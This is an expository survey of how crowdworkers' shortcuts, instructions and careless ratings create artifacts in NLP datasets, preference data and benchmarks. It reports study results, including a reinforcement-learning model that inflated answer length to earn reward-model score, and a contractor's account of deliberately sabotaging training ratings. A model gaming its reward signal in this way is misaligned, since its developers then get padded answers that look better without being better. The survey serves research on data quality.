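| zebra | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The formula can overrate rare words. "Zebra", in the last row, gets the highest score because it happened to occur twice, both times in contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before calculating, which pushes the scores of rare words towards zero and leaves common clues near the top.

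No single word predicts the label for many examples. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in about 134,000 SNLI pairs and found "Nobody" 592 times. 93 percent of those hypotheses were contradictions, so the word is a very reliable clue, but only for a tiny share of the data. A classifier restricted to the ten most informative words barely beat the majority baseline. The 67 percent comes from many small habits, so a requester could not find the problem by searching for one repeated sentence, as they could with the insult template.

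Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models of the time, which were given the premise as well as the hypothesis. The best of them scored 93.4 percent on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7 percent on those it had got wrong. On MultiNLI the scores were 87.6 and 64.1 percent. Even the lower scores are far above chance, so the models had learned some of the task. The gap probably overstates their dependence on clues, because the examples that the simple classifier got wrong include those whose wording points to the wrong label, and some may be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples does not solve the problem either. If a requester removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mainly in entailments and neutral hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

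### The habits of individual writers

About 380 people wrote the MultiNLI examples, more than 1,000 each on average. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) investigated whether models pick up the habits of particular writers in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They used BERT, then a near-state-of-the-art language model, with MultiNLI and two smaller sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (84 writers) and CommonsenseQA (132 writers).

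They began by attaching the writer's identity code to every example. The code contains no information about a question's subject, so it can help only if a writer's examples share something related to the answer. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 percent, could easily be chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their text alone. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MultiNLI's busiest writers.

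Geva and colleagues next tested BERT on examples by people whose work it had not been trained on. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of writers tested, by 12 to 23 points compared with a random split of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. Results for the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points worse to 6.5 better on CommonsenseQA and from 4.6 worse to 2.5 better on MultiNLI.

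A drop like this could also mean that the writers missing from the training data wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10 to 30 percent of each person's examples into the training data, replacing the same number of others. A few extra examples shouldn't help much with hard questions, but they would let a model learn the writer's habits. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It barely changed on MultiNLI, and Geva and colleagues concluded that the differences there came mostly from difficulty.

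MultiNLI thus has obvious artifacts but only faint patterns that identify individual writers, which suggests that its writers used many of the same formulas. Hundreds of people could have arrived at these formulas independently because they save everyone the same effort, or because everyone read the same instructions.

### Measuring shortcuts worker by worker

The most direct evidence that workers save effort comes from *Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022). The researchers asked 73 Mechanical Turk workers to write challenging multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded the time and keystrokes for each of the 1,225 questions. From these records they calculated several signs of mental shortcuts. Some were signs of low effort, such as spending little time or writing a short question. Others were writing habits, which included typing the right answer before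 the wrong ones, taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, copying the passage's wording, and reusing the same words from question to question.

None of these signs proves that a worker took a shortcut, so Malaviya and colleagues compared them with tests of cognitive reflection, puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. Among the 49 workers who completed the tests, those who showed more of the signs tended to score worse, with moderate correlations. The puzzles measure ability as well as willingness to think, and the researchers included a verbal version partly because the usual one also depends on mathematical skill. Some of what they call shortcuts may still reflect the limits of a worker's ability.

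Workers who showed the strongest signs of taking shortcuts wrote questions that models could more easily answer with part of the input missing. They also wrote more invalid questions, and more that a reader could answer by matching words in the passage. The time and effort workers spent were only weakly related to whether models could answer their questions from partial input. Workers' writing habits predicted this better, so a requester who checks only for workers who finish quickly would miss much of the problem.

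The effect on trained models was modest. Malaviya and colleagues trained a model on questions from the one-third of workers who copied most from the passage, and tested it on questions by everyone else. It scored 83.8 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. A measure that combined all the signs gave a similar gap. The sign closest to a template is reuse of the same words across a worker's own questions, and a model trained on questions from the workers who did this most scored no worse than the comparison models (86.9 percent against 86.6). These differences are imprecise because each test used only a few hundred training questions.

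Shortcuts did not become more common as workers wrote more questions. However, the researchers had asked people to stop after 32 questions, in eight batches of four, so the results can't show whether someone who writes a thousand would start to rely on formulas.

### Patterns that the requester supplied

DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic, is a real counterpart to the earlier hypothetical case in which sample questions beginning with "How many" misled conscientious workers. In its instructions, 70 percent of the sample questions asked "How many" yards, points, goals or the like, and 62.5 percent of the questions that workers then wrote did too.

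In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets and found that crowdworkers often repeated word patterns from the requester's samples. For each dataset, they identified the most common pattern in the samples and searched for it in the finished data. On average, 73 percent of the samples and about 60 percent of the workers' examples contained the pattern. In five datasets, it was more frequent in the workers' examples than in the samples.

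Workers could produce a match of this kind without copying, because "how long" is the ordinary way to ask about duration in English. To test this, Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students, using instructions with and without samples. The table compares their results with the published test data for the same two tasks, one about how long events last and the other about which person or thing a phrase refers to.

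| Writers and instructions | Duration questions with "How long" | Reference questions with "What is the name" |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no samples | 38% | 8% |
| Students, with samples | 68% | 32% |
| Crowdworkers, with samples | 88% | 60% |

The samples strongly influenced what the students wrote. The crowdworkers followed the samples even more closely, so shortcuts may also have played a part. But the experiment was very small, with ten students writing five questions per task, and the students and crowdworkers also differed in training and in how much they had to write.

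Parmar and colleagues also trained smaller models only on examples that contained the dominant pattern. Across seven datasets, these models averaged 55.9 on test examples with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it. On DROP, the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. When trained on the full datasets, which also included other wordings, the models averaged 56.4 and 52.4, and the gap on DROP disappeared. A formulaic majority appears to do less harm when the rest of the data is varied. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the patterns.

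SNLI was not among the 14 datasets, but its guidelines contained an example that could have produced several of the recipes. The premise was about two dogs running through a field. The entailment, "There are animals outdoors", used a more general word for the dogs and left out their number. The neutral hypothesis added a purpose by having some puppies running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets at rest on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers. It can't explain every pattern, though, because its contradiction contains no negative word, and "nobody", "no" and "never" are among the strongest clues in the data.

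The form of the task may limit what workers write, even without a sample to copy. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) quotes a 2017 warning from Zhang and colleagues that asking people to make up hypotheses in this way was unlikely to capture a wide range of commonsense inferences.

### Evidence that could separate the two causes

*The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) examined a dataset in which each worker read the first four sentences of a story and wrote both a sensible ending and a wrong one. A simple classifier that used only the style of a single ending identified which kind it was 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because the same people wrote both kinds, the result reflects how the task changed their writing, not differences between writers. They may still have found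 a quick way to write each kind of ending, so the study doesn't rule out shortcuts.

Language models earn no wage and don't get tired, but they also write formulaic examples when given crowdworkers' instructions. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to three language models. A classifier given only the hypotheses predicted the labels with 86 to 96 percent accuracy on the models' sentences, compared with 72 percent on the crowdworkers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Two of the words that indicated a neutral hypothesis in Llama 2's data, "Someone" and "catch", came from the example in the prompt.

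So instructions can produce strong artifacts even when the writer is a language model, which gains nothing by saving time. That doesn't establish that the instructions caused the artifacts in the crowdworkers' writing. Language models are repetitive in their own ways, and SNLI may have been in their training data, although their hypotheses shared little wording with the workers'.

Expert writers also produced formulaic examples. For *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) hired 145 students of Chinese and other languages to write a Chinese version of the task, and limited how much each could write. A classifier given only the hypotheses still scored about 66 percent. In part of the project, writers had to supply three contradictions for each premise, only one of which could contain a negative word. The word "only" then replaced negative words as a leading clue.

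That substitution fits both explanations. The rule changed the pattern, which shows that instructions matter, but the students then switched to another easy construction, as people saving effort would. They were also paid a piece rate of about four US cents a pair, so the study does not compare forms of payment.

A better experiment would vary pay and instructions together. A requester could randomly assign workers to a piece rate or an hourly wage, and within each group to instructions with or without samples, then give everyone the same premises. If workers take shortcuts mainly for money, a hypothesis-only classifier should do worse on the hourly workers' sentences, whichever instructions they read. The form of pay should make little difference if samples are the main cause. Following workers through several hundred examples would also help, because priming by a sample should show from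 the start, whereas a recipe learned through repetition should become more common with practice. None of the studies above did this, so although they trace some patterns to instructions quite convincingly, the share due to pay remains unknown.

### Instruction data for chat models

Writers of supervised fine-tuning data have a looser task. They invent a request that a user might make and write a good answer to it. These examples usually have no label that could be guessed from the wording, so the hypothesis-only test doesn't apply. The equivalent dangers are repeated requests, stock openings and a narrow range of topics.

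Repeated phrases at least are easy to count. *TuneAhead* (2026), which describes a method for predicting how well fine-tuning will work, uses the following ratio for sequences of n words:

Rep_n = Σ max(c(g) − 1, 0) / Σ c(g)

Here c(g) is the number of times sequence g occurs. Suppose a worker submits "Write a short poem about cats", then the same request about rain and about trains. Each request contains three sequences of four words, making nine in all. "Write a short poem" and "a short poem about" each occur three times, so each adds two repeats, and the ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. *TuneAhead* calls heavy repetition a known predictor of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to perform well on new ones. But the ratio for a whole dataset is the same whether one person wrote a phrase fifty times or fifty people wrote it once each.

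Most published comparisons are between human and machine writing, and the human writing is usually more varied. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two human-written collections of requests, Dolly and No Robots, with two produced by language models. One measure was the compression ratio, the size of a text divided by its size after compression, which rises with repetition. The ratio was 2.58 for Dolly and 2.47 for No Robots, compared with 2.84 and 3.20 for the synthetic sets. On a measure of long phrases that recur across requests, Dolly scored 2.95 and No Robots 4.10, compared with 5.73 and 6.96 for the synthetic sets. No Robots compresses less than Dolly but repeats more long phrases, so which of the two human collections is more varied depends on the measure.

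Human-written datasets aren't always more varied than machine-written ones. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) scores datasets on variety of vocabulary, where higher means more varied. UltraChat, which is machine-written, scores 73.9, above the human-written OpenAssistant collection (69.6) but below Dolly (76.6), which is also human-written. Alpaca, another machine-written set, scores 64.1.

These figures are weak evidence about paid crowdworkers, because employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. In newer collections, workers may have submitted some chatbot output as their own writing. Data for training robots offers a closer parallel to low-effort writing. The instructions that accompany recorded demonstrations often repeat the same phrasing and cover few kinds of command, according to *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*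 (2026). But the creators of many of those datasets treated language as secondary, so the repetition may reflect what they asked for.

There is better evidence that formulaic data can harm a modern language model, though it comes from templates that researchers made on purpose. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2, an openly available family of models, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as facts about countries or genres, had its own grammatical pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, answered 94 percent of questions correctly when they used the pattern it had learned for that kind of fact, but only 40 percent when they used the pattern for another kind. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the expected pattern, the model still gave the original answer 93 percent of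 the time.

By analogy, if three workers wrote most of the medical requests in a dataset and opened them in the same way, a model might learn to associate that opening with medicine and respond badly to requests on other subjects that open the same way. But Shaib and colleagues used a single pattern for every kind of fact, which is far more uniform than any realistic collection of human requests. The results from Parmar and colleagues suggest that the effect would be weaker if the rest of the dataset were varied.

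Evidence of this sort does not yet show how large the effect is in practice. Measuring it would require counting each writer's repeated requests, stock openings and topics in chat data from paid workers, then comparing models trained with and without the repeats. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used a design that would suit this comparison, fine-tuning the same model on 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, including some with varying numbers of duplicates. However, its data came from existing chat collections, not from a group of paid writers whose habits could be traced.

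## Careless ratings in preference data and human evaluation

Workers who write examples leave sentences that a requester can search for repeated wording. Workers who rate responses may leave only a click.

Raters on Outlier, a platform for paid AI data work, read anonymised chats between real users and a model and score the model's responses against a rubric. Nieman Lab describes one rater, a freelance journalist who worked mostly in 30-minute blocks. Most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour. In the simplest preference task, the rater only marks the better of two responses to a prompt. Developers train models on these choices and also count them to compare models.

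### Why any click is a valid answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that a comparison like this usually has no true answer, because people can legitimately want different things. In their model, a careful rater shown prompt x chooses response y₁ over response y₂ with probability p(x, y₁, y₂), and a careless one chooses y₁ with probability 1/2. If 60 percent of people would prefer y₁, a careful rater picked at random will choose y₂ 40 percent of the time. A requester who sees a vote for y₂ can't tell whether the rater held a minority view or never read either response.

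Some comparisons have a right answer, for example when one response gets a date wrong, but somebody has to check the date, and even people who are trying can miss the error. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers had people relabel a set of verified comparisons without help from language models. The new labels matched the verified ones 81 percent of the time on objective tasks and 76 percent on subjective ones. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that more than 20 percent of the labels in many preference datasets are noise, but that figure includes honest mistakes, so it doesn't measure carelessness.

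### Three ways to avoid reading

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat. The response on the left says no and explains why in two sentences. The response on the right says yes in eight confident bullet points. A rater in a hurry has three easy ways to choose between them.

| Shortcut | Choice on the rice question | Pattern over many comparisons |
|---|---|---|
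| Answer at random | Either one | None |
| Always choose the same position | Left, if that is the habit | The same button every time |
| Follow a surface cue | Right, because it is longer and sounds sure | The longer or more confident response wins on either side |

If the requester shuffles the order of the responses, a rater who always clicks left will give each model about half the wins, just as random clicking would. Without shuffling, whichever model is on the left benefits every time. Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that a judge that always picks the first text scores 0.5, which can hide a real preference. In the runs it examined, position decided a median of 40 percent of the items. When raters give scores instead of choosing a winner, the equivalent shortcut is to give everything the same number, as some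 of Krosnick's survey respondents did.

*COMPASS* (2022) reports that Ippolito and colleagues hid one check question among every 11 in a 2019 story-rating task on Mechanical Turk, and that workers did little better than chance on these checks.

Raters who rely on surface cues are harder to catch, because they often give the same answer a careful rater would. Longer responses often contain more information, and well-organised ones are often better. A requester who measures agreement between raters may therefore see nothing wrong.

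### Story ratings on Mechanical Turk

The best-known study of careless rating, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), tested GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose stories soon wandered off the subject. The study first surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate machine-written text. Of these, 32 did not report how they had selected workers, and 35 did not report what they had paid.

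The researchers then took 200 story prompts from Reddit. For each prompt they had a story by a Reddit user and one by GPT-2, both cut to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, for $0.20 a story. Other workers saw the human and machine stories side by side, for $0.35 a pair. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. The table gives average scores, with the human story first. Three groups of workers rated the human stories on different days, so the first row shows ranges.

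| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time did not reliably rate human-written stories higher than GPT-2's, and the result depended partly on the day. The teachers saw a clear difference in everything except grammar, where GPT-2 did as well as people.

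Many workers were certainly skimming. Mechanical Turk's own timings were misleading because people opened several tasks at once, so Karpinska and colleagues measured the gaps between submissions. One worker appeared to average 360 seconds a story but had a median of 13 by this measure, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. The fee was meant to pay at least $14 an hour, but at 13 seconds a story it paid about $55. Excluding workers with a median below 40 seconds removed 42 percent of the ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 percent in individual experiments. On one day, this raised the average coherence score of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements made little difference. Even among workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99 percent approval rating, the 40-second cutoff would have removed 35 percent of ratings.

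Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, though, because workers who saw human and GPT-2 stories together noticed that GPT-2's were worse. Karpinska and colleagues think workers who saw only machine stories became more generous because they had nothing better to compare them with. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. The teachers had also read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, unlike the workers who rated only GPT-2's. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the gap between teachers and workers came from effort and how much from skill or practice.

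Agreement was also a poor guide to effort. The teachers agreed on the likability of a story no more often than chance. When two of them discussed 60 of their most disputed ratings of other qualities, they settled about 80 percent. In about a fifth of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier score.

### Crowds and experts since 2025

More recent studies of AI writing often ask readers to compare a human text with an AI one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers and 131 people recruited through the research site Prolific compared human and AI excerpts with the same content, without knowing which was which. The Prolific judges needed a college education and a perfect acceptance record. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) also used blind pairs, with both trained and general readers. Even when everyone has both texts to compare,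 a difference between the groups could come from taste as well as effort.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which experts and ordinary readers had opposite preferences. In two, average readers rated AI writing above human writing, in one case even that of leading writers. In two others, literary experts preferred professional writers' work to AI writing. The studies used different models and writers, but ordinary readers may have different tastes from experts, however carefully they read.

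Crowdworkers also rated empathy more generously than experts did in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), with higher average ratings on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic replies. The paper suggests that they lacked training and responded more to what the writer seemed to intend than to the words. Random clicking could have contributed, since it pulls averages towards the middle of the scale and would raise them wherever the experts' scores were low.

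Attention checks have not produced close agreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 AI assistant responses in a study that included attention checks. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The language model o3 agreed better with the workers' average (0.58). The researchers tended to agree with o3 in the cases they examined where it differed from the workers, and wondered whether the workers had lacked knowledge or spent too little time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in text labelling. Crowdworkers' labels matched those of human coders less closely than language models' labels did, although the researchers had disabled copying and pasting and run several checks for bots and poor data.

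In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers that models or people had written from retrieved documents. Agreement was only 0.11 to 0.19, where 0 is chance. It rose to between 0.38 and 0.43 after the researchers corrected for each worker's estimated competence, which suggests that some workers were much less reliable than others. But experts also barely agreed (−0.01 to 0.09) on 290 pairs for which the crowd had mostly failed to reach a majority, so many of those pairs probably had no clear winner.

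So crowds still differ from experts, even with better designs and more screening. But none of these comparisons measured effort directly, so they don't show that the workers were careless.

### Confident errors and long answers

The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes earlier evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge the form of a text more than its content. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested one aspect of form, a confident tone. They instructed several language models to answer either confidently, as if they knew the subject very well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. One group of Prolific workers rated the responses for overall quality, and another marked specific faults, including factual errors. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of fault.

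The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but that could be because confidence makes an answer look good or because good answers sound confident.

These workers were not clicking at random. In an earlier part of the study, which recruited and checked workers in much the same way, some pairs included a response to a different prompt, and raters scored that response lower more than 97 percent of the time. This test catches people who don't read at all, but not someone who reads a confident claim about a product's battery life and decides not to look it up. Checking facts takes much more work than noticing that a response is off topic, so workers could pass the test and still skip the fact-checking.

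Length is another easy cue. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this cue from human choices to a trained model. Of the paper's three datasets, only WebGPT, with about 19,600 comparisons, used paid or recruited human annotators. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the annotators' choice 55.7 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a scoring model like the preference model Anthropic built from its red-team data. Among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers then trained a language model with reinforcement learning to earn higher scores, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

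Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from length by sorting the answers into 20-token bands and comparing the scores before and after training within each band. Only about 2 percent of the gain remained. This estimate is rough because few of the old and new answers were of similar length. With a more cautious version of the training, which kept answers shorter, 15 percent of the gain remained.

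A weak tendency in the human choices became a strong one in the reward model because the model learned little else from the data. It had low confidence on most of the comparisons, and its confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. The researchers also removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This eliminated the correlation with length, but the model then predicted the annotators' choices correctly only 52.6 percent of the time, down from 61.5 percent.

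The annotators may have had good reasons for preferring longer answers, which can be more informative. The result matters for careless rating because a cue that influences few choices can still have a large effect after training. The models were small and from 2023, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current systems. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that reward models learned from unstable labels without any visible change in standard performance measures, so developers who watch only those measures may not notice a problem in the ratings.

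### Careless cue or sincere preference

A rater who picks the longer answer without reading it makes the same click as one who reads both and likes the extra detail. Repeating the task can identify some careless raters. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose showing the same items again in a later session, asking equivalent questions in different words, and randomising the order. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training Singhal and colleagues studied.) People who have no opinion or click at random should often contradict themselves.

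Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore matters a great deal, but this doesn't prove that the remaining ones were right. An inconsistent annotator may be careful but torn between two reasonable views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that judgments also shift with a rater's state during the work.

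Repeating items won't expose a rater who always chooses the longer answer, because they will pick the same answer each time. To detect this, a requester would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same, for example by padding an answer with sentences that add no information. Raters who prefer the padded version are responding to length, though some may sincerely like a slower explanation.

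To separate those two groups, the requester could plant a factual error in the longer answer and tell a random half of the raters about it before they choose. If the raters who know about the error mostly pick the shorter answer, many of the others probably chose the longer one because they hadn't noticed the error. If both halves prefer the longer answer, they probably value something else about it more than accuracy. Reading times would help show whether raters who missed the error skimmed the answer or read the error and believed it. Asking raters to explain their choices is less reliable, because the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* did not notice that researchers had swapped their preferences.

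Hosking and colleagues come closest to such a test. An overall score can reflect a sincere taste for confident writing, but their second group of workers had to say whether a response was factually wrong, so when they missed more errors in confident responses, they were making mistakes rather than expressing a preference. The study can't show how many of these workers would have found the errors with more time or better pay.

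### Random votes and deliberate bad ones

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined how the ranking would change if some visitors didn't care which response won. They replaced a share of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones and recalculated the positions of three models.

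| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the votes with random ones, two of the three models moved five places, in opposite directions, and the third did not move. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5 percent and then rose five at 10 percent, so part of the movement must depend on which votes were replaced. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, which made their positions easier to disturb. The researchers also had to treat the original votes as correct, although some were probably careless too, and the true share of apathetic voters is unknown.

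The site also could not easily find careless raters by looking for people who disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students, with no time limit, to judge answers to open-ended questions on five qualities. Their Fleiss's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the qualities and pairs of models, so even committed raters often agreed little more than they would by chance.

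Random votes distort a ranking just as much when the raters are paid. The 10 percent figure, however, was an assumption, so it can't be used to estimate how common such votes are in paid work. Paid raters have more reason to vote without reading, because they must click something to get their fee, while visitors to Chatbot Arena earn nothing by voting and can leave without doing so. But a requester can track workers over hundreds of ratings and stop paying careless ones, while Chatbot Arena identifies voters only by their IP addresses. Careless votes could therefore be either more or less common in paid work.

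At least one paid rater says they have chosen at random. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media mainly about contractors dismissed for using AI, quotes a contractor who had worked on models for several companies. The contractor described two ways of rating responses. One was to "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly", and the other was to pick the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training.

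This is a single anonymous account, so it doesn't show how common either behaviour is. The random choices are low-effort data, but sabotage saves no work, because a person has to read the responses to know which is worst. Sabotage also consistently trains a model towards bad responses, whereas random choices favour no response in particular. Zhao and colleagues found that votes with a purpose could move models further in the rankings than random ones. When 10 percent of votes went to a chosen model, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 rose seven places and Llama-2-7b-chat rose four.

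The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The contractor may be right if several people judge each comparison and the company uses the majority choice, but if only one person judges it, there are no other votes to correct a bad rating.

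## Test questions written to pass a filter

Besides votes, researchers can compare models using a fixed test, in which each question has an official answer and a program counts how many of those answers the model matches. A test that every model passes doesn't show which is better, so requesters want hard questions, and many use an existing model to find them. A worker writes a question, the model answers it immediately, and the worker earns a bonus only if the model's answer is wrong. Researchers call this adversarial data collection. Some requesters reject any question the model answers correctly.

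### Four ways to make a model fail

Suppose a worker has to write questions about this invented passage: "Ann Reid opened the Harbour Café in 1987. She ran it for six years and then sold it to her cousin, who closed it in 2001."

| Kind of question | Example | Official answer | Why the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | How long did the cousin own the café? | Eight years | It has to work out the date of the sale first |
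| Ambiguous | When did Reid's time at the café begin to end? | 1993 | The question has no single answer |
| Obscure | What colour was the café's first sign? | Green | The worker remembers the sign, but almost nobody wrote about it |
| Wrong official answer | In what year did Reid sell the café? | 1992 | The worker miscounted, and the model correctly answers 1993 |

Only the hard question serves the requester's purpose. The obscure one has a right answer, and some tests are meant to measure rare knowledge, but a wrong answer to it reveals nothing about how well a model reads. All four questions pass the filter because it only compares the model's answer with the worker's and can't show which is wrong.

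The filter also concentrates honest mistakes. Let e be the share of questions that have a wrong official answer when workers write them, and a the share of sound questions that the model gets right. If the model never happens to repeat a worker's mistake, the share of wrong answers among the questions that pass is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

If workers make a mistake in one question out of 20 and the model gets 70 percent of the sound questions right, 15 percent of the questions that pass the filter have a wrong official answer. That share rises to 34 percent if the model gets 90 percent right, and to 72 percent if it gets 98 percent right. The workers make mistakes at the same rate in all three cases, but fewer sound questions pass when the model is better.

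### Checking who was wrong

The usual remedy is to have other people answer the question too. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, did this for natural language inference, the task behind SNLI. They gave each Mechanical Turk worker a short passage and a label, and asked for a sentence that fit the label but would fool the model. The worker saw the model's probabilities after every try and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the two later rounds.

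When the model got a sentence wrong, other workers also labelled it. The sentence counted as a confirmed error if two of them agreed with the writer, and a third broke ties. Writers earned the bonus only for confirmed errors, so they got nothing extra for a mislabelled sentence that only looked like a success. Nie and colleagues built their test sets entirely from confirmed errors.

| Round | Sentences the model seemed to get wrong | Sentences with a confirmed error | Share of apparent errors confirmed |
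|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

About half of the apparent model errors failed the check. The share that passed fell after the first round, when a stronger model replaced the original one, as the formula would predict. Some of the rejected examples were not mistakes by the writer, because whether a sentence is neutral or a contradiction is often a matter of judgment. Without the check, though, a requester would have paid bonuses for all of them.

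A sentence can pass the check with a correct label and still carry its writer's habits. Nie and colleagues therefore kept some writers' work out of the training data. Before training on any of the new data, BERT scored 19.9 percent on these writers' test sentences and 19.8 percent on the whole test set, so their sentences were apparently no harder. After training on all three rounds, it scored 46.3 percent on the reserved writers' sentences and 50.5 percent overall, so BERT seems to have learned some of the other writers' habits even though every test sentence had passed the filter.

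A test built this way is also unfair to the model that the workers were trying to fool. In the third round that model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. After training on the first two rounds, RoBERTa scored 20.4 percent on the third-round test and BERT scored 33.4 percent, although RoBERTa did better on SNLI, by 92.9 percent to 90.9. BERT scored higher on the third-round test because the questions had not been selected for BERT's failures.

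### What models learn from adversarial questions

Developers also train models on questions collected this way, hoping that hard examples will make the models more reliable. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised study in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They showed Mechanical Turk workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and paid $0.75 for five questions about each. One group wrote questions with no model involved. Two other groups tried to write questions that a model would get wrong, either BERT or a similar one called ELECTRA. They earned another $0.15 for each question that succeeded, which could double their pay. A total of 741 people wrote questions, and separate workers checked about a fifth of the questions.

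The researchers made two training sets from the questions that the group working against BERT had written. One contained only questions that had fooled BERT, and the other was a random sample of all the group's questions. They matched both with a set of ordinary questions, taking the same number from each passage. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the official one after it had trained on each set.

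| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training data helped on the first two tests, whose questions had also passed a model filter, and hurt on the other three. The pattern was stronger when the model being trained was BERT itself. On nine of twelve tests from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and on six of them the difference was more than ten points. Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones narrowed the differences.

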